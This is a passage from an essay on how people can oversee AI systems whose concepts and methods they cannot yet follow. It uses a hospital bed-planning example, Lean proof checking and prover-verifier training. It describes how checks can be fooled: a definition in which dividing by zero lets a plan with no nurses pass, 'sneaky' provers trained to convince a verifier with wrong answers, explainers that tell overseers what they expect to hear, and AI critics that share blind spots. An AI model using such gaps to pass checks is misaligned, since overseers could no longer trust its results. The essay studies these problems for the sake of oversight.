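Some words may have no exact definition for a system to preserve when it revises its concepts. *Fundamentally Fuzzy Concepts Can't Have Crisp Definitions* suggests that "cooperation" and "human values" are such words. People probably first called one practice cooperation, then others that resembled it, and the accidents of that history shaped the word's boundaries. A simple formula will therefore get some cases wrong. Defining cooperation as "maximising joint welfare", for example, would include two people who never interact.

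A commenter replies that people could replace "cooperation" with precise concepts that serve them better, as mathematicians did with "polyhedron". The essay's author agrees, but warns that the new concept may leave out something people wanted. Leaving out a few odd solids did little damage to geometry, but an exact definition of "harm" could leave out an injury to someone.

A more hopeful reply is that people extend vague concepts all the time without needing an exact definition. The Virginia case, for example, ended nine years before the model law appeared. Language models learn from a vast record of such extensions, including the arguments over brain death, so they may learn both how people normally use a word and how they extend it. This is plausible for cases that resemble those in the record. The evidence so far is mixed, since Drucker and Mahowald found that, when judging counterexamples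 to everyday definitions, a model often accepted ones that people rejected.

The reply also gives the human simulator a legitimate use in deciding whether an outcome counts as harm. For that question, the health service wants something close to a forecast of what people would conclude after learning all the facts and arguing about them, whereas a forecast of what people will believe is no substitute for knowing whether the diamond is in the vault. But the people judging harm would need the facts in words they understand, so the system would first have to translate its own model accurately.

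The forecast might not have a single answer, either. Byrne, Veatch and the Catholic organisations disagreed about death largely because of their values, and more facts might not have settled the disagreement. A system that adopted the majority's answer would in effect abolish New Jersey's exemption, although nobody had voted to remove it.

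## What oversight can do when understanding lags

The official may have to decide on this winter's plan before anybody understands slack-coupling. Her decision can still have value, because some oversight tasks require less understanding than others. She can reject the plan knowing only that it fails at something she wants, but to correct it she usually has to know why it fails. Premise 3 of the drift argument, that people cannot oversee what they cannot follow, therefore goes too far in implying that her decision would be worthless.

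### Checking a result without understanding the method

How much an overseer can do depends on whether people can state the goal and check that the system has met it, and on whether anyone can explain the system's method. There are real examples of each combination.

| | People can explain the method | People can't yet explain the method |
|---|---|---|
| **People can state the goal and check the result** | The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | The Riemann proof in its first days |
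| **People can't do both** | The clinical tests for brain death | Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture |

Anyone can check the Jacobian counterexample by hand, and Tao explained where it comes from. Doctors can explain every test for brain death, but no further test can settle whether a patient who meets the criteria is dead in the sense that matters to a family. The abc conjecture is stated precisely, but specialists can't confirm Mochizuki's proof or agree on what its disputed step means.

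Premise 3 fails for the Riemann proof. Mathematicians could have rejected it if the checks had failed, and they had good grounds to accept it before they could explain it. Similarly, Carter points out that people have taken metformin for diabetes for over 70 years although nobody fully understands how it works. Trials can show that a drug lowers blood sugar without showing how.

### What people still have to read

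People still have to read the statement a checked proof establishes, but for the Riemann proof this is a small job. According to pengowray's *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, two files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 contain the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statement clause by clause. Alpöge's release also includes a statement about a family of related functions, which covers only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Some of these functions have zeros with real part exactly 0, so including 0 in that range would have made the statement false.

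Lean would have exposed that mistake, because a false statement has no proof. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. For example, Lean gives every division a value, and Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, list 2 ÷ 0 = 0 among the resulting hazards. Suppose that the bed-planning system has to prove that no ward exceeds two patients per nurse, and it defines workload as patients divided by nurses:

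- a ward with 8 patients and 4 nurses has a workload of 2, which meets the limit;
- a ward with 8 patients and no nurses has a workload of 0, which also meets the limit.

Lean would therefore accept a proof that a plan is safe even if the plan sent every nurse home. Each step of the proof would be correct. The fault is in the definition of safety, which should require at least one nurse in any ward that has patients. Subtraction can cause a similar problem, because 2 − 3 = 0 in Lean's natural numbers. A ward with 10 beds and 13 patients would be counted as having 0 spare beds, so every plan would satisfy the rule that spare beds must never fall below zero.

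Experts make such mistakes too. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing 50 theorem statements in Lean by hand and reviewing them. AI audits then found errors in 11 of the 50. In seven other cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, that the theorem needed to be true. The 50 statements were mostly the easiest to formalise from the 207 papers the team considered.

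Sometimes the code proves something other than the headline result. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena's estimate that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a contribution of 21 machine-checked theorems to a shared proof project, none of which was a step toward the target result. Counting checked theorems would have suggested progress while the target was still unproved.

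One safeguard is to have people vet the statement before anyone has a proof. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked whether an AI proof was a big deal, Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should first confirm the statement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) recounts that the statement included an unintended extra assumption, which the proof luckily didn't use. OpenAI's later proof about the Navier–Stokes equations reused a statement from the same public collection, so outsiders could read it before the proof existed.

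Another safeguard is a blind read-back. In the system that *Prove2Me* (2026) describes, an AI agent receives a formal statement and its definitions, but not the original source, and puts them into ordinary language. A person who can't read Lean can then compare the result with the original, and a mismatch means something has gone wrong. In the nurse example, however, an agent might well translate the definition as "patients per nurse", which would match the original and hide the fault. *EconCSLib* (2026), which uses a similar step, calls checking statements the key bottleneck.

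No formal test can remove the need for judgement here. Chow (2025) argues in *Mathlib as a source of definitions* that a formal system can't settle whether a formal definition expresses an informal idea, because the informal idea is not part of the system. Hardly anyone disputes that the formal definition of an idea like "group" matches the informal one, but people might dispute a formal definition of "enough nurses".

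### Why most decisions have no such statement

The official can't define a good winter in twenty lines. She wants few deaths, few frightening transfers, fair treatment of distant towns and staff who don't resign in February, but she can't say in advance how much of one to give up for another. If she set a numerical target for each, the system could meet the targets in ways she would reject, as it could with the nurses.

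She also couldn't check the plan before relying on it, because its results come later and depend partly on luck. The metformin comparison understates this difficulty, because doctors could give the drug to some patients and not others, whereas a region has only one winter at a time.

A program can check some of the plan's goals, such as that no nurse works two shifts at once and that every ambulance journey takes under an hour. The official should leave these checks to the program so that she has more time for the rest of the plan. She needs some understanding to judge the rest, and researchers and mathematicians have proposed several ways to provide that understanding or to cope without it.

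### Training systems to write for a weaker checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a strong model to write solutions that a weaker model could check. They used school mathematics problems with known answers and repeated two steps:

1. A small model, the *verifier*, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the *prover*, plays one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role it earns rewards for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

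The sneaky solutions reveal which errors the verifier misses, so the next verifier is trained to catch more of them. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that the new verifier accepts.

People then had up to 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers rewarded a prover only for right answers, its solutions became hard for people to judge and eventually almost unintelligible. Over successive rounds of verifier training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. This is encouraging because only models had played the game.

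Training a model to make its answers easier to check also made it less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that such a model got 60% of answers correct, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. They propose splitting the work between a *solver*, which finds the answer, and a *translator*, which rewrites the solution so that a weaker model can check it. In their experiment, the solver scored 57.0% and the translator 56.9%, while a single model trained in the older way scored 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

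The translator only has to preserve the solver's answer, not its reasoning. This hardly matters for a sum, where any valid method will do, but it matters a great deal for a bed plan. A translator could defend the plan with a tidy argument about spare capacity that had nothing to do with why the solver chose it, and the official would learn nothing about when slack-coupling stops working.

The method is also limited by the size of the gap between the two models. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose output was hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything, though they can't rule out that poor settings caused the failure. If they're right, the method may stop helping people when systems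 get far enough ahead of them.

Clear reasoning can also be long. In a comparison by Roytburg and colleagues, three of the models whose reasoning was most useful to weaker models wrote about 3,800 to 4,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, while one of the most concise models wrote 686. An official with fifty decisions to review might not have time to read the clearer reasoning.

At its best, this kind of training teaches a prover to fill in missing steps for the reader, as Betti did for Galois's readers. But those readers also had to learn what a group was, and school mathematics doesn't test whether a prover can teach a new concept.

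### New terms with worked examples

A system could instead signal when it needs a new word. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) propose that a system use any internal concepts but maintain a vocabulary shared with its users. In one of their projects, a user can ask why the system chose its plan over the one she expected. The system searches for an explanation in terms she has already supplied. If it finds none, it treats the vocabulary as incomplete. For a system with more knowledge than its users, they suggest using methods from tutoring software to teach people the missing concept.

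The weak point is that the system must detect the gap. Kambhampati and colleagues warn that a system interpreting what people want may settle for a wrong reading in familiar terms instead of detecting that it needs a new term. Explanations could fail in the same way. If "spare capacity" fits most of the plan's choices, the system might never mention slack-coupling.

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts from examples is still the study of the four grandmasters, which had no control group. Mathematicians also relied heavily on worked examples to learn new concepts, but Bombelli's readers could choose their own equations. If the system picks all the examples, they may come only from cases where the concept works. The official should therefore supply some of the cases, including the strangest winter she can remember.

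### Asking the overseer to predict

To test whether an overseer has understood an explanation, and not merely found it fluent, we can hide the system's next choice and ask her to predict it. Suppose she sees 20 new situations, each with two possible transfers, and says which one the system will pick. If she were guessing, she would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score of 15 would be good evidence that she had learned something.

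Asking people whether an explanation helped is less informative. *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a small study of this kind, in which 20 volunteers answered questions about whom to trust, with and without AI explanations. The explanations raised accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25%. These averages don't show whether people also became more confident in their wrong answers, which is what an overseer has to worry about.

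Testing explanations on a model would be cheaper than testing them on people, but the results can mislead. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. With ordinary AI explanations, people did little better than chance, while a language model given the same explanations was right 76.4% of the time. Explanations from a model trained using records of human decisions raised people's accuracy to 63.8%. The researchers suspect that the language model tested in place of people could already spot AI writing. Such a substitute may therefore be safe when the material provided contains everything needed, as in Kirchner and colleagues' school problems, but unsafe when the model can fill gaps that a person can't.

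An official who scores well on a prediction test may still be unable to oversee the system well. She could predict every choice in ordinary winters by using a shortcut that fails in an unusual one, so the test should include unusual winters. She could also predict every choice without being able to tell whether the system should make it. Prediction tests check her understanding of the system, whereas Bombelli could check the concept itself against an equation whose answer, 4, was already known.

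### Who checks the explainer?

Carter would rather build new infrastructure than slow down. He wants systems designed to explain discoveries rather than make them, and a "translation layer" between human and AI science. This would give AI discoveries an almost unlimited supply of willing interpreters, whereas Galois found one only after his death.

Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, thinks it would reduce people to messengers. He compares them to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is guaranteed either one win and one loss or two draws, without learning to play. He regards even Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample as a report of an AI's thoughts.

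In that case it matters little where the thoughts came from. Tao's steps are algebra that a reader can work through, so a reader would soon catch a false one. The objection is much stronger when the reader can't check the steps. An explainer rewarded for people's approval could learn to tell them what they expect to hear, the problem Christiano and colleagues illustrated with their example of a diamond in a vault.

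A second AI system could look for faults in the first one's explanation. This helps most if the two make different mistakes. If each misses 5% of serious faults independently, both will miss only 0.25%, but if they learned from the same text and share blind spots, the figure could be as high as 5%. People can tell which figure is closer only by testing both systems on cases where the answer is already known.

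The idea behind the sneaky prover could also be used to test the human reader. The health service could mix deliberately false explanations with the real ones and record how many the official catches, so that it at least knows how reliable her approval is. If 10 of every 100 real explanations are wrong, and she accepts all the good ones but catches only half of the bad ones, then 5 of the 95 she accepts are still wrong.

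### Making reliance wait for understanding

Mathematicians have proposed stricter rules for publication. Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that nobody can explain as "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified".

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, is milder. It suggests that mathematical organisations might require "human descriptions of central arguments" when automated tools produce those arguments. It also leaves responsibility for correctness entirely with human authors, and asks mathematicians choosing tools to consider whether their values "may be worth a delay in obtaining results". In a critique titled *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman finds the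 recommendations more concerned with preserving the culture of mathematics than its values. That may be true of the authorship rules, but requiring human descriptions serves understanding, which the declaration lists among those values.

A talk is a better test than a signature because the audience can ask questions. The official could be required to present the bed plan to intensive-care doctors from other regions before it takes effect. If she can't explain why the limit is 0.4, they will find out within minutes. An AI tutor could coach her to recite good answers, though, so the doctors would need to ask about cases the tutor hadn't seen.

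Such rules also give people a reason to become interpreters. Weinreich goes further and proposes that anyone who shows they understand a paper as well as its author, as Liouville and Betti did, could claim co-ownership of it, even after publication.

By contrast, Hales (2026) argues in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that what matters in mathematics is its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. On that view, a theorem that machines have checked thoroughly is ready for use. The two positions are compatible if publication and reliance follow different rules, so that a journal can wait for a talk while engineers use the theorem. The bed plan has no proof, so the official can't use Hales's argument to justify skipping the wait.

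### What waiting costs

Waiting works only if understanding eventually catches up. Whether it does depends on how fast results arrive and how fast people can digest them, which a rough calculation can illustrate. Suppose that:

- AI systems produce 700 results worth explaining in the first year, about the size of OpenAI's October release;
- the number doubles every year;
- 20 teams each digest five results a month, or 1,200 a year between them.

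Five a month is the rate at which Browning and colleagues wrote formal statements, so it is generous for explaining whole proofs.

| Year | New results | Still waiting at year's end | Time to clear them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 1,400 | 200 | 2 months |
| 3 | 2,800 | 1,800 | 1.5 years |
| 4 | 5,600 | 6,200 | over 5 years |

Doubling the number of teams only postpones the problem by a year. Explaining only the most important tenth of the results helps more, since the original 20 teams could then keep up until the end of the fifth year. A backlog never forms if the teams' speed also doubles every year, but only AI explainers seem likely to achieve that. So a rule against relying on results until people understand them either keeps many results out of use or depends on AI explainers, which somebody has to check.

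Rushing can also do harm. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), some of the leading figures in formalised mathematics, support a large effort to put mathematics into formal language but warn that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

For a single decision, the official can compare the harm from using the concept with the harm from not using it. Suppose slack-coupling would prevent 10 emergency transfers in most winters but cause 200 extra ones in a winter where the concept fails. Using it is worthwhile on average only if it fails in fewer than about one winter in twenty. She can't establish that from five past winters or from a program that checks the arithmetic, but she might if she understood why the measure works. Until then, she could try the plan in a few hospitals and keep the old rules ready for the others, which would limit the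 damage from a failure while keeping some of the benefit.

### Conditions that no remedy supplies

All these proposals lack several things that helped people absorb earlier concepts. One is a large group of people with a reason to care, which the Riemann proof had from the start. Slack-coupling might matter more to the patients of one region than the Riemann hypothesis does, but few people outside that region's health service will ever study it. Without a community of people studying it, slack-coupling can't reach Tao's last stage, in which the community settles on the right form of a result.

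Independent discovery, which eventually vindicated Heegner, is also hard to arrange. If a second AI system trained on much the same text arrives at slack-coupling from the same hospital records, that is weaker support than Heegner got.

A supply of answers that people know for themselves may be the hardest condition to replace. Bombelli's readers could trust his rules because they had such answers, and an overseer can use them to test an explainer or notice a bad definition. People get them by doing the work without the system. If hospital managers stop planning beds because the system does it better, within a few years nobody will be able to say which of two small hospitals ought to run short. The service could preserve that skill by having its staff plan a few wards by hand every winter, even if their plans are worse.
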